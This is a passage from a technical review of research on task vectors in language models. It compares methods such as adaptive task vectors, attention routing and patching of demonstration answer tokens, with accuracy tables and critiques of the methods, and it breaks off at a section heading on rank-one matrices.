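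*Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to read the query and produce a vector for each layer of the large model, then adds these vectors at the last token. *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes where the model attends instead of adding a vector. Its method, In-Context Routing, finds directions that recur in the model's attention when it processes demonstrations from many kinds of task. It then trains a small network, the router, to set how strongly to push attention along those directions for each query. Neither method uses demonstrations at test time.

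The table shows their accuracy on Deduplicate.

| Method | Examples used | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive task vectors | 8 | 3.1% | 56.2% |
| Adaptive task vectors | 128 | 26.6% | 60.9% |
| In-Context Routing | 8 | 10.2% | 32.0% |
| In-Context Routing | 128 | 13.3% | 42.2% |
| Task Operator | 8 | 17.2% | 65.6% |

With the same eight examples, the fixed averages do better than either method. Only the adaptive vectors with 128 examples beat them, and only in the smaller model. This is weak evidence against the need for query-specific information, because eight examples are very few for training. The comparison especially disadvantages In-Context Routing, which is meant to learn from many tasks and then work on new ones, as the title of its published version, *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*, indicates. It also scored below 7 percent on English-to-French translation in every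 setting, so its results on Deduplicate probably reflect the amount of training data more than the task.

A success for adaptive vectors would be hard to interpret anyway, because a vector that depends on the query could contain part of the answer, worked out by the small model, as well as a description of the task. Xiong and colleagues did not report this comparison for Reverse, where it would have been most useful.

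### Why Deduplicate recovers less

On Deduplicate, the operator recovers between 71 and 86 percent of few-shot accuracy, less than on Reverse. One possible explanation is that the model still needs to read the demonstrations to a limited extent while it answers. The model must skip letters it has already written and write new ones, and its heads may retrieve different information from the demonstrations in these two cases. A single average would mix the two.

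But much of the shortfall seems to come from noise in the averages. When Xiong and colleagues kept only the more important places, choosing how many without using the test answers, accuracy on Deduplicate improved in all four models and recovery rose to between 79 and 98 percent. In Qwen3 8B, the pruned operator got 96 of 128 sequences right, compared with 98 when the model had the demonstrations. The operator's parameters were still fixed averages, so most of the full operator's loss in that model did not come from being unable to reread the demonstrations.

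More demonstrations also helped. When Xiong and colleagues extracted operators from separate batches of eight demonstrations in Llama 3.1 8B and averaged them, accuracy on Deduplicate rose from 28 percent with one batch to 46 percent with eight batches, which was better than putting all 64 demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy also depends heavily on which demonstrations are used. Over ten random draws in Qwen3 4B, the operator averaged 27 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the 17 percent in the main results came from a rather unlucky draw.

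The results are least convincing when the prompt's labels change. With "Q" and "A" as labels, recovery on Deduplicate was at least 77 percent in three models but only 30 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. With a plain arrow, Qwen3 8B removed duplicates correctly 35 percent of the time with demonstrations and 8 percent with the operator, a recovery of 22 percent. This may be partly because the arrow format has fewer template tokens, and so fewer tokens with their own averages. Xiong and colleagues tested Reverse in only one format, so it is unclear whether its recovery would stay high in others.

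The Deduplicate results also complicate the claim that the task information must reach many positions. In Qwen3 8B, a function vector came fairly close to the full operator, so a single vector can apparently supply most of the information the answer tokens need in that model. In the two Llama models, function vectors failed, while the operator recovered 72 and 75 percent. The information may have to reach the answer tokens in all of these models, but some seem able to spread it there from one place, while others need the experimenter to insert it at those tokens.

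### Blocking access to the demonstrations

A more direct test would leave the demonstrations in the prompt and stop some tokens from attending to them. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) masks all attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer upwards, so the model has to finish the translation with what the lower layers have already gathered. For reversal, an experimenter could block this attention from the query tokens alone, or from the answer tokens alone. If the model still reversed sequences with the answer tokens blocked in this way, those tokens would not need direct access to the demonstrations, and the poor result without the operator on them would partly reflect the roughness of the averages.

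The same test would suit Li and colleagues' conjecture about counting, a task nobody seems to have tried with the Task Operator either. The answer is a single word, so there are no later answer tokens to cut off from the demonstrations, but the query words could be cut off. If masking the demonstrations from the query words ruined counting but left the model able to give the position of the colour in the list, that would support the idea that the model marks each word as a colour or non-colour only when the demonstrations prompt it to.

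## What if the rule can be inferred only from several examples together?

The demonstration "Japan → Tokyo" shows almost by itself that the task is to name a country's capital. But "monkeys → 1" could mean that the rule is to answer 1 for strings of more than five characters, for plurals, for animals or for everything. If the model has to combine several demonstrations to find the rule, a single vector may fail because the information from them is never combined at the token the vector is taken from.

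Zheng, Ma and colleagues first proposed this idea in a 2024 preprint, *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, and tested it on these two tasks and several others in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026). In the preprint, one demonstration raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70 percent, and further demonstrations added little. On the length rule (1 for more than five characters, otherwise 0), the model needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80 percent.

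Part of this need for examples comes from the rule itself. The strings have 1 to 10 characters, and the demonstrations must include both a five-character and a six-character string to determine the boundary. If all lengths are equally common, eight random demonstrations include both only 31 percent of the time. Still, a learner that already knew the rule was a length threshold would be unsure about only 14 percent of new strings, and could score about 93 percent by guessing on those. So the model also has some trouble finding or applying the rule.

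### Patching the demonstrations' answer tokens

Zheng and colleagues use prompts such as "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". They compared two interventions. The first is the standard task-vector patch, here taken from the final "is". The second copies the states at all the demonstrations' answer tokens, here the 0s and 1s, into the answer positions of another prompt. That prompt has the same number of demonstrations, but with different strings and random labels, so the model can get the rule only from the copied states. They call the final-token state a global task vector and the answer-token states local task vectors. (These are the answers in the demonstrations, not the tokens of the model's own answer, where the Task Operator had to act to restore Reverse.)

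They tested the length rule on strings of only *a* and *b* and on strings of any letters. In another task, the answer depends on whether a digit is at least 5, and in a third, on whether the second of two coordinates is at least as large as the first. For comparison, they included five tasks that rely on knowledge from training, such as capitals. The table shows accuracy in LLaMA 7B. "Averaged" means they averaged the states over many prompts for the same task.

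| Task | Full prompt | Final token, one prompt | Final token, averaged | Answer tokens, one prompt | Answer tokens, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, only *a* and *b* | 79% | 49% | 63% | 66% | 58% |
| Length, any letters | 80% | 55% | 56% | 65% | 61% |
| Digit at least 5 | 69% | 63% | 57% | 65% | 68% |
| Digit at least 5, 2024 preprint | 64% | 55% | 62% | 60% | not reported |
| Coordinates, 8 demonstrations | 59% | 53% | 49% | 59% | 52% |
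| Coordinates, 16 demonstrations | 67% | 53% | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| Country to capital | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 83% |
| Person to religion | 87% | 49% | 71% | 80% | 92% |

On the length rule with any letters, the final-token vector scores 55 or 56 percent, where guessing scores 50 percent. Using the states of the answer tokens gives 65 percent, a 15-point gain over guessing that is half the gain from the full prompt. Accuracy also rose as Zheng and colleagues copied the states of more demonstrations. These results are reasonable evidence that the answer tokens hold information about the rule that a vector from the final token does not convey.

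The digit task doesn't fit the pattern as well. In the preprint, the averaged final-token vector scored 62 percent and the full prompt only 64, so one vector carried nearly everything the demonstrations provided. In the 2026 version, the averaged vector does worse than the one from a single prompt, whereas it did better in the preprint. Whatever the reason, a single vector does not always fail on a threshold rule.

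Results for seven more models are more mixed. With the better version of each method, the answer tokens beat the final token in 28 of 40 comparisons across all eight models, tied in one and lost in 11. They won 14 of 16 comparisons on the length rule but only 14 of 24 on digits and coordinates. The evidence is therefore strong for the length rule but weak for threshold rules in general.

The largest exception is Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on LLaMA. Its averaged final-token vector scored 78 percent on digits and 80 percent on coordinates, while the full prompt scored 71 percent on digits and no more than 58 percent on coordinates. The 80 percent appears for both 8 and 16 demonstrations, so it may be one measurement reported twice. An averaged vector draws on many prompts with the same boundary, so it can contain more evidence than any one prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, the final-token vector fails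 on antonyms, a task that needs no threshold, scoring 13 percent compared with 73 percent for the answer tokens and 70 percent for the full prompt.

The comparison also favours the answer tokens because their prompt contains labels, and even random labels indicate that the answer should be 0 or 1. The final-token vector goes into a bare prompt, and when it fails, the model often outputs something other than a label, which Zheng and colleagues count as wrong. A model that gives a non-label on a fifth of the queries and guesses on the rest would therefore score 40 percent, so a score near 50 percent can still reflect some information about the boundary. Putting the final-token vector into the prompt with random labels would make the comparison fairer.

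Zheng and colleagues also tried two tasks with longer answers on Llama 3 8B. On translation, the answer tokens scored 81 percent and the final token scored 79 percent. On two-digit addition, the scores were 61 and 50 percent. With 100 samples per task, even the 11-point difference could be chance. The model can also infer the task from a prompt such as "11+22 =" without any vector, so the addition scores are hard to interpret without a zero-shot baseline.

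### What the answer tokens contain

The state at an answer token might record only the length of the string and its label. To test whether it contains something more abstract, Zheng and colleagues removed the length information. They averaged the answer-token states for each string length and found the ten directions that best predict those averages. They deleted each state's component along these directions, put what remained back into the model and let the model finish its computation. They repeated this at every layer.

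The deletion ruined performance in the early layers but did little harm from around layer 13. They conclude that the later states encode a high-level abstraction of the rule that no longer depends on the exact length. In a separate analysis consistent with this, states for different lengths were furthest apart at layer 2 and gradually moved closer together, while states for the two labels stayed apart throughout.

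A simpler explanation for the deletion result is that by layer 13 the final token has already received the information it needs. Copying the answer tokens worked best between layers 6 and 10, so deletion becomes harmless only after the layers where these states matter most. In this task the length also determines the label, so directions that separate the ten lengths probably separate the two labels as well. If deleting both does little harm, the model may no longer be using the states at all. Zheng and colleagues also chose to delete ten directions partly because this number preserved task information in later layers, which builds some of the result into the method. A more informative test would delete the length from states at layers 6 to 10 and check whether copying them still restores the rule.

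Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a more detailed account of what label tokens do. They studied how three models of three to four billion parameters classify sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. On their account, the label tokens work like a small lookup table. Heads in the middle layers write the class of the preceding sentence into each label token. This class serves as the token's key, which determines how much attention the token receives, and the label itself is the value. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads attend to the label tokens whose keys match the query's class and copy their labels.

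They tested the two parts separately. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout Qwen3 4B's prompt, patching only the values at the label tokens in nine upper layers reproduced 86 percent of the swap's effect on the answer. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, patching only the keys in those layers reproduced about 80 percent of the effect.

If the length rule works in a similar way, the model may compare the query with the demonstrations and retrieve a label without ever forming a rule at the final token. The final token would then hold the answer to that query. A vector extracted after a dummy query would carry the dummy's label, which is correct for half the queries when the two classes are balanced. This would explain scores near 50 percent, but not the outputs that are neither 0 nor 1. It is a guess, because the model learned pleasantness as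 a category in training and may not have learned "more than five characters" as one.

Models sometimes fail to learn the rule at all, so a vector made from the prompt can't be expected to carry it. Gao and Gao found that the models they tested never learned rules about word parity, the third letter of a word or digits, however many demonstrations they received. Adding a class signal to the label tokens by hand raised accuracy from 50 to 71 percent, so the later heads could use the signal, but the model had not produced it.

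### Does each demonstration hold a copy of the task or a part of it?

When many answer tokens carry information about the task, each could hold the whole task or only a part that the model has to combine with the others. Zheng and colleagues tested these possibilities by erasing answer tokens. On the capitals task, accuracy hardly changed until all of them were erased, as one would expect if every demonstration carried its own copy. On the length rule, accuracy fell gradually with each token erased, which suggests that each contributes a part.

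Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, make the stronger claim that no single position is enough to transfer a task. They gave Llama 3.2 3B five demonstrations of one task, such as repeating a word. They then tried to make it do another, such as capitalizing the word, by replacing activations with averages from ten prompts for the second task. Replacing the activations at one position never worked in any of the 28 layers, although a simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the demonstration positions. Replacing the activations at all the demonstrations' output tokens in layer 8 worked in 94 percent of 50 trials. Replacing them at every demonstration token worked in 96 percent, and replacing them only at the inputs never worked.

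When patching a single position, they tried the last token of the demonstrations, a separator and the first token of the query, but not the final token before the answer. The 0 percent result therefore does not test the standard task vector. Hendel and colleagues had patched that final token in prompts that demonstrated a conflicting task, and the model switched to the patched task in most cases.

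The 96 percent also comes from only one pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs of their eight tasks, the mean was 16.7 percent, and only seven pairs reached 50 percent. One of the seven transfers capitalizing into a prompt about doubling numbers. Capitalizing a number leaves it unchanged, so the model presumably succeeds just by copying. Changing the output format could block transfer completely. For example, capitalizing a word did not transfer to capitalizing it and adding a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the demonstrations' output tokens encode a template for the answer more than an abstract task.

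Their results suggest that the demonstrations hold copies of the task rather than separate parts of it. Replacing 7 of about 19 output tokens gave 1 percent transfer, replacing 10 gave 10 percent, and replacing all of them gave 90 percent. They infer that every output token contributes something necessary. But neither erasing the last demonstration token nor adding noise there harmed the original task, so the original demonstrations must be highly redundant. The model probably kept doing the original task because the untouched tokens still showed it. Most of their tasks, such as "cat → CAT", are also fairly clear from one example, so the study provides little evidence about rules that need several.

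### When does a weighted sum lose the rule?

If each demonstration contributes a part, adding the parts together might still produce a usable vector. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are close to such a sum. To isolate the contribution vᵢ of example i, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples. They then looked for weights wᵢ that satisfy

function vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

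They fitted one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so a weight depends on an example's place in the prompt, not its content. The match was very close, but the cosine similarity often stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 even when they took the contributions from the wrong prompts. Much of the match therefore comes from what all prompts for a task share. Injecting the sum into bare prompts provided better evidence, as it gave most of the original vector's accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the sum kept at least 82 percent of that accuracy.

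However, a single clear example can identify any of the tasks in this study. Some prompts mix clear and ambiguous examples. "let → let" could mean giving the past tense or copying the word, while "make → made" rules out copying. The model gives more weight to the clear examples. In prompts with five examples, the two clear ones had weights of 0.39 and 0.50, and the largest weight on an ambiguous one was 0.21. But the clear examples were always in second and fourth place, so one set of weights fixed by position could favour them.

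Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified one-layer model that distinguishes two tasks. If the best such model does better than chance, it assigns the same vector to every clear example of a task and gives less attention to ambiguous ones. This works because one clear example is enough to identify the task. When the rule is a length threshold that could lie anywhere, no single example identifies it. A six-character string labelled 1 shows that the threshold is at most six, but a five-character string labelled 0 is needed to show that it is no lower.

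Adding the contributions of separate demonstrations can lose the threshold in a rule. Suppose all demonstrations have equal weight, and each contributes an amount proportional to its string's length, in one direction if the label is 0 and in another if it is 1.

| Prompt | Lengths labelled 0 | Lengths labelled 1 | Total for 0 | Total for 1 | Answer for length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6 | 7, 9 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
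| B | 3, 5 | 6, 10 | 8 | 16 | 1 |

The two prompts require different answers for a six-character string, but their sums are identical, so no later layer could recover the difference from the sum alone. Dong and colleagues derive another limit for rules that treat inputs differently.

But a sum can preserve a threshold if the weights depend on the examples. Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, prove this for a single attention head with two trainable parameters, λ and μ. Each example is a number Xᵢ between 0 and 1, with label Yᵢ = 1 if Xᵢ is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The head estimates the threshold as

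estimate = Σ Xᵢ exp(λYᵢ + μXᵢ) / Σ exp(λYᵢ + μXᵢ)

This is a weighted average of the examples. The parameter λ gives more weight to examples labelled 1, and μ gives more weight to larger numbers. When both are zero, the estimate is the mean of the examples, which carries little information about the threshold. When both are large and in the right proportion, nearly all the weight falls on the largest number labelled 1, which is just below the boundary. The paper proves that gradient descent finds this solution from a suitable starting point, and that the error due to having only N examples then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

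The same method would work on prompts A and B, with the direction reversed. Attention would concentrate on the shortest string labelled 1, which has seven characters in A and six in B, so the two sums would differ. This shows that attention can work this way, but not that language models use it this way, because the head is trained only on thresholds, with the relevant feature and the label for each side already fixed.

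The model could also keep the rule by giving each combination of length and label its own direction. Even an equal-weight sum would then record which combinations had occurred, and a vector with 4,096 entries has more than enough dimensions for twenty such directions. The later layers would still have to compute the boundary from this record, which they might not be able to do.

So the finding that function vectors are nearly additive is consistent with the failure on the length rule but doesn't explain it. A sum of the examples' contributions loses the threshold when those contributions overlap and the weights don't pick out the examples near the boundary. If attention also depends on the query, as in Gao and Gao's lookup, the sum may work for one query but not the next. Applying Wang and colleagues' method to the length rule could help separate these cases. If examples near the boundary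 get more attention wherever they appear in the prompt, one fixed set of weights should fit much worse than it does on Wang and colleagues' tasks.

The choice of demonstrations would matter in such an experiment. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous demonstrations with ones that point more clearly to a single rule, using the same queries and between two and eight examples. The clearer demonstrations gave higher accuracy on both tasks tested, and the gap generally grew with more examples. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that when several concepts fit the demonstrations, a failure to recover the intended one may be due to the demonstrations rather than the model. For the length rule, every prompt could include a five-character and a six-character string. If the full prompt then worked well but the final-token vector still scored near 50 percent, ambiguous demonstrations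 could not explain the vector's low score.

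## Does a task with several steps need a new vector at each step?

Some tasks are easy to infer from examples, unlike the length rule, but combine several rules. If "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes", the model has to give an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation. It may handle these as a chain of subtasks, gathering only what it needs for the first one before it starts the answer and working out each later one when it reaches it. A task vector taken from the last token of the prompt would then cover only the first subtask, however carefully the experimenter extracted it.

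Tikhonov and colleagues proposed this explanation after their survey, in which single vectors failed on tasks such as sorting a list or classifying several items.

### Turning car descriptions into records

They generated sales descriptions of cars and asked the model to turn each one into a record in JSON, a common text format for structured data. One description is of a gray Mercedes in Vancouver. It also gives the horsepower, mileage and price, but the record keeps only three fields:

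{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}

The fields always come in this order, and the few-shot prompt contained seven examples.

For the main test, they gave Llama 3 8B a new description without examples and had it predict the matching record one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens already in place. At each step they replaced the current token's state in layer 15 with a state from the last example in the few-shot prompt, then checked whether the model predicted the right next token. They tried the states of the arrow and every record token in that example, and also ran the model without replacing any state.

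The results form a matrix of ones and zeros. Each row is a step in writing the new record, and each column is a token from the example's record, which was for a green F8 in Berlin. A one means that copying that token's state produced the right next token. The ones for field names and values lie on a diagonal. If one vector carried the whole task, its column would contain only ones.

| Next token in the new record | Source of the only state that worked | Without a patch |
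|---|---|---|
| color | Opening brace | Wrong |
| gray | Colon after "color" | Wrong |
| city | Comma after "green" | Wrong |
| First token of "Vancouver" | Colon after "city" | Right |
| model | Comma after "Berlin" | Wrong |
| First token of "AMG GT" | Colon after "model" | Right |

The state of the colon before "green" in the example makes the model write "gray" for the new car. The state therefore gets the model to find the colour in the new description, rather than just containing the example's answer. The state of the colon before "Berlin" does not produce "gray", so the colons are not interchangeable. The field names are weaker evidence. Every record contains "city", so the state of the comma before it may simply contain the prediction that "city" comes next.

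Tikhonov and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 descriptions. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token.

| Next token | No patch | Task vector at the arrow | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| color | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The colour | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| city | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| model | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

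The ordinary task vector makes almost no difference, even to the first field. Under the chain explanation, a vector for the first subtask should at least help with the colour. In the matrix, the arrow's state doesn't produce the opening brace either.

The comparison favours the matching states, because they are inserted exactly where the model makes the prediction, while the task vector is inserted once, at the start. But the matrix partly controls for this. When Tikhonov and colleagues copied the arrow's state directly into the later tokens, the model never produced the right next token. This suggests that the arrow's state lacks the information needed for those predictions, though the matrix covers only one pair of cars.

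A more serious problem is that overwriting a whole state also replaces its information about the current position in the record. In any text, the colon after "city" will have a different state from the colon after "color" because the preceding words differ. The matrix might therefore show a similar diagonal for a task that a single vector handles well, such as translating a sentence. Without such a task as a control, the diagonal is weak evidence that the examples supply something different at each step.

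Without a patch, the model gives the right colour a probability of only 2 percent, even with "color" in the prompt. Patching in the matching state raises this to 61 percent, so the state must contain something from the examples beyond the field name.

### A different task for each word

Li and colleagues tested six mixed tasks, each combining two or three subtasks from antonyms, capitals, French translation and naming the company behind a product. With a task vector at the final colon, the models often got the first answer right but mostly failed on the rest. This result fits the chain explanation better than the car records do, because here the vector does cover the first subtask.

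They then looked for the later subtasks at the commas in the answer. They copied the state of the comma before an answer in an eight-shot prompt to the matching comma in a run without demonstrations. Accuracy on the next answer was 20 to 46 percent across six Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. When they copied the state of the final colon to the comma instead, accuracy was below half a percent in every model. The colon's state therefore does not make the model do the next subtask even at the right place, so distance is not the only reason the vector fails on later answers.

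The comma states were just as narrow. On any answers after the next one, accuracy never exceeded 2 percent.

Still, 20 to 46 percent is less than a vector usually achieves on one of these subtasks alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the model splits the information about a later subtask between the colon and the comma. In their plot of the vectors, the vector for antonyms alone was close to, but distinct from, the vector for antonyms as the first part of a mixed task. The difference could come from information about the later subtasks or from the different vocabulary in the prompts. Researchers could test whether the information is split by patching the colon and the commas in the same run and checking whether the later answers improve.

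A vector's effect lasted longer on some tasks that repeat one operation, such as turning "fall, everybody, intact" into "rise, nobody, broken". Li and colleagues conclude that a vector can cover a longer answer when the answer doesn't divide into separate subtasks.

Another possible reason is that the model's first answer gives it a worked example to follow. Once it has changed "fall" to "rise", that example may be enough for it to continue with "nobody", even if the vector no longer has any effect. In a mixed task, the first answer doesn't show the second operation, and it may even mislead the model into repeating the first. To separate the two explanations, one could give the model the correct first answer without any vector and measure how often it continues correctly.

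### Using the same vector at every step

If a task repeats one operation, it might be enough to insert the same vector at each token of the answer. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on ordinary sentences, adding a function vector for English-to-French translation at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated. Given a sentence asking for a synonym of "link", the model wrote "lien" and then sometimes continued in French, translating the rest of the sentence. They report this as an example and give no score, and a model that has already written some French is likely to write more of it even without the vector.

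On other tasks, using the same correction at every step worsens results. Kwon and colleagues fitted a matrix to predict how demonstrations would change a model's final-layer state, given the state without them, and then added the predicted change. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on maths word problems, scored by accuracy, and on English-to-French translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

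| Where they fitted the matrix | Where they applied it | Maths problems | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 22% | 28 |
| First answer token | First answer token | 20% | 30 |
| First answer token | Every answer token | 2% | 17 |
| Every answer token | Every answer token | 29% | 30 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | – | 50% | 36 |

A matrix fitted only to the first token ruins the later ones, even in translation, where the model applies the same operation throughout. So the first token needs a different correction from the rest. But this is weak evidence about the middle layers, where task vectors work, because the method acts in the final layer. The state there mostly concerns the next word, and the first word of an answer differs from later words in many ways unrelated to the task.

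### Two rules in a one-word answer

The main evidence against the chain explanation is that a single vector can carry two rules at once. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to name the capital of the last country, which means choosing "France" and then turning it into "Paris". Todd and colleagues made a function vector for this task without using any demonstrations of it. They started from three simpler tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first item. Then they combined the vectors:

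last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The calculation makes sense if each vector is roughly the sum of one part that selects a word and another that says what to do with it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel:

(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

They did the same for seven other operations on the last word. Each cell of the table lists accuracy with ten demonstrations, then with a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, then with the vector built by arithmetic.

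| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32 / 15 / 60% | 81 / 91 / 94% |
| Capitalize the word | 91 / 64 / 76% | 99 / 93 / 95% |
| Capitalized first letter | 75 / 76 / 95% | 67 / 60 / 68% |
| Company that makes a product | 35 / 30 / 41% | 49 / 34 / 34% |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29% | 98 / 93 / 94% |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29% | 98 / 69 / 69% |
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7% | 67 / 43 / 47% |
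| French translation | 45 / 16 / 6% | 84 / 13 / 17% |

Across these models and Llama 2 13B, the vector built by arithmetic beat the extracted one in 17 of 24 cases, tied in three and lost in four, though many of the differences are small. The vector built by arithmetic beat the demonstrations in seven cases. The results on capitals are hard to explain unless the vector carries both rules. If it carried only "give a capital" and the model chose one of the five countries at random, accuracy would be about 20 percent, far below the 60 and 94 percent in the table.

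The method does not always work. In Llama 2 13B, the arithmetic vector for capitals reached 37 percent, compared with 73 percent for the extracted vector. The arithmetic vectors for French translation failed in all three models, but the extracted vectors also did poorly, so the arithmetic was not the only problem.

In Llama 2 70B, the vector extracted for capitals scores 91 percent, more than the demonstrations do, so a single vector can hold two rules whether or not it can be built from parts. The vector arithmetic also shows that the parts are fairly independent. Todd and colleagues suggest this may be because models use one mechanism to find a word in the list and another to transform it.

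*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) also reports some success with two transformations. It trained one vector for antonyms and another for English-to-French translation, then added them to make the model give the French antonym of an English word. The sum did less well than a vector trained on the combined task, but was still competitive.

Adding two vectors gives the same sum in either order, so the sum cannot distinguish "double the number, then add one" from "add one, then double it". The examples above don't reveal this limit because the order of their steps is either obvious or makes little difference.

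### One token or many

When a one-word answer requires two rules, a model can still apply them in sequence, but it does so across layers at a single token. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 such tasks on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*. One task was to give a word's antonym and capitalize it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". When they blocked attention to the demonstrations from a middle layer upwards, the model tended to give "slow", the result of the first rule alone. It gave "Slow" only when it could attend to the demonstrations for more layers. In an ordinary run, "slow" was also most readable in the middle layers, before "Slow" overtook it. A vector taken from too early a layer could therefore miss the second rule, but a search over layers should usually find a better vector.

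They also averaged the state at the final token over prompts for the combined task, then patched that average into bare prompts for each rule on its own. Across six tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, recovery averaged 66 percent but varied greatly. For example, with the vector for capitalized antonyms, recovery was 92 percent on antonyms and 24 percent on capitalizing.

The vector could contain the second rule despite the low score. If it carries both rules, the model should turn "fast" into "Slow", which counts as wrong when the task is only to capitalize it. The best layer was also chosen separately for each rule, so the 92 percent could come from a layer before the second rule appears. The 66 percent therefore shows that the rules are partly separable, but it doesn't measure how well one vector does the combined task.

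When both rules contribute to one word, the model applies them at the token that holds the vector, in the layers above it. In "lower, Athens, artistes", the model has to apply the second rule at a later token, after writing other words. The combined vectors therefore show that one vector can hold two rules, but their success doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' results. In their mixed tasks, the model doesn't seem to put the later rules into the colon's state in a form it can use, though a vector trained on correct answers might still carry them.

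### Reversal and sorting

The chain explanation fits reversal and sorting much less well, because each task uses the same rule throughout. To reverse a list, the model writes the last item, then keeps writing the item before the one it has just written. To sort numbers, it keeps writing the smallest number not yet in the answer. Each output depends on the model's position and the answer so far, but the model doesn't need a new instruction for each step.

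The replay experiments of Xiong and colleagues support this for reversal, because one set of averages worked for every token of the answer. If one set also worked for the car records or the mixed tasks, the diagonal in the matrix would mostly reflect the model's changing place in the record. If it failed, those tasks would need something new from the demonstrations at each step, unlike reversal.

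The explanation could still apply to reversal in a weaker form, where the model needs the same information again at each step. A simple test would be to add the same function vector at every token of the answer, as Todd and colleagues did for French.

Reversal has one change of rule, between the first letter and the rest. The first step is the same as picking the last item of a list, which single vectors can often do. If the vector covers only that step, the patched model should usually get the first letter right and then go wrong. Xiong and colleagues score only whole sequences, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens. When the task is to shift a list, the rule changes at the last step. The model copies the second word onwards and then has to go back for the first, so a vector that covers only the copying should fail mainly on the final word.

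Some of the failures that led Tikhonov and colleagues to their explanation involve changing steps. To categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model must alternate between copying an item and labelling it, whereas sorting requires no such alternation. The patched model only copied the three items, as if it were doing the first step without the second. But the model also copied them when no vector was patched in, so the copying isn't evidence that the vector carried that step.

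Counting is an even poorer fit, because the answer is a single word, so there is no later token where a second subtask could begin. The model could still count colours in two internal steps, first identifying them and then adding them up. But single vectors often work on two-rule tasks with one-word answers, so two steps alone would not explain why they fail on counting.

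## Can one vector carry a rule that treats inputs differently?

In the car records that Tikhonov and colleagues studied, a model applies different rules at different points in its answer. Other tasks have a one-token answer but need different rules for different queries. After "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model should output "d", because the demonstrations capitalize lowercase letters and lowercase capitals. A task vector is the same for every query, so perhaps it can carry either rule but not both.

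Dong and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically and built what they call bijection tasks to test it. A bijection pairs the members of two sets one to one, so the mapping also works backwards. A bijection task mixes queries in both directions.

### A vector as one blended demonstration

Their theory concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Suppose each demonstration pairs an input vector xᵢ with an output vector yᵢ, and the query is q. The dot product xᵢ·q is a number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Apart from constant factors, one well-trained layer of this kind predicts

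ŷ = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q) = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ) q

The layer adds up the demonstrations' outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. The sum in brackets is a matrix that estimates the rule. If the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs, this matrix is YXᵀ.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A single demonstration contributes yᵢxᵢᵀ, which has rank one because it turns every query into a multiple of yᵢ. Adding demonstrations can raise the rank.

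Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector acts like one demonstration blended from the originals. If β is a list of weights, one per demonstration, the blended input is Xβ and the blended output is Yβ. A patched prompt contains only this one demonstration, so the estimate becomes

W′ = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, no matter how many demonstrations went into the blend. Multiplying it out gives a sum of terms βᵢβⱼyᵢxⱼᵀ, which pairs every output with every input, including inputs from other demonstrations. The blend therefore loses the information about which output belongs to which input.

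In small linear transformers, a patched vector did about as well as one ordinary demonstration, as the conjecture predicts. Dong and colleagues also looked for signs of blending in real language models. The output token of each demonstration drew mainly on its own input–output pair, and the final arrow drew on all the output tokens just before the layer where patching works best. When they changed one demonstration at a time, later demonstrations affected the vector more than earlier ones, as their theory predicts. These results are good evidence that the vector combines many demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the later layers treat the result as a single demonstration. The near-additivity that Wang and colleagues found in function vectors doesn't settle this either, because a sum can keep the pairings if each term contains its own pair, as in YXᵀ.

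Dong and colleagues called this the Linear Combination Conjecture in their 2025 preprint. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and described the single demonstration as "distilled" from the originals instead of as a linear combination of them. They now claim less about how the model combines the originals, but the rank argument still holds because any single input-output pair gives a matrix of rank one.

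### Why a rank-one matrix cannot swap two items

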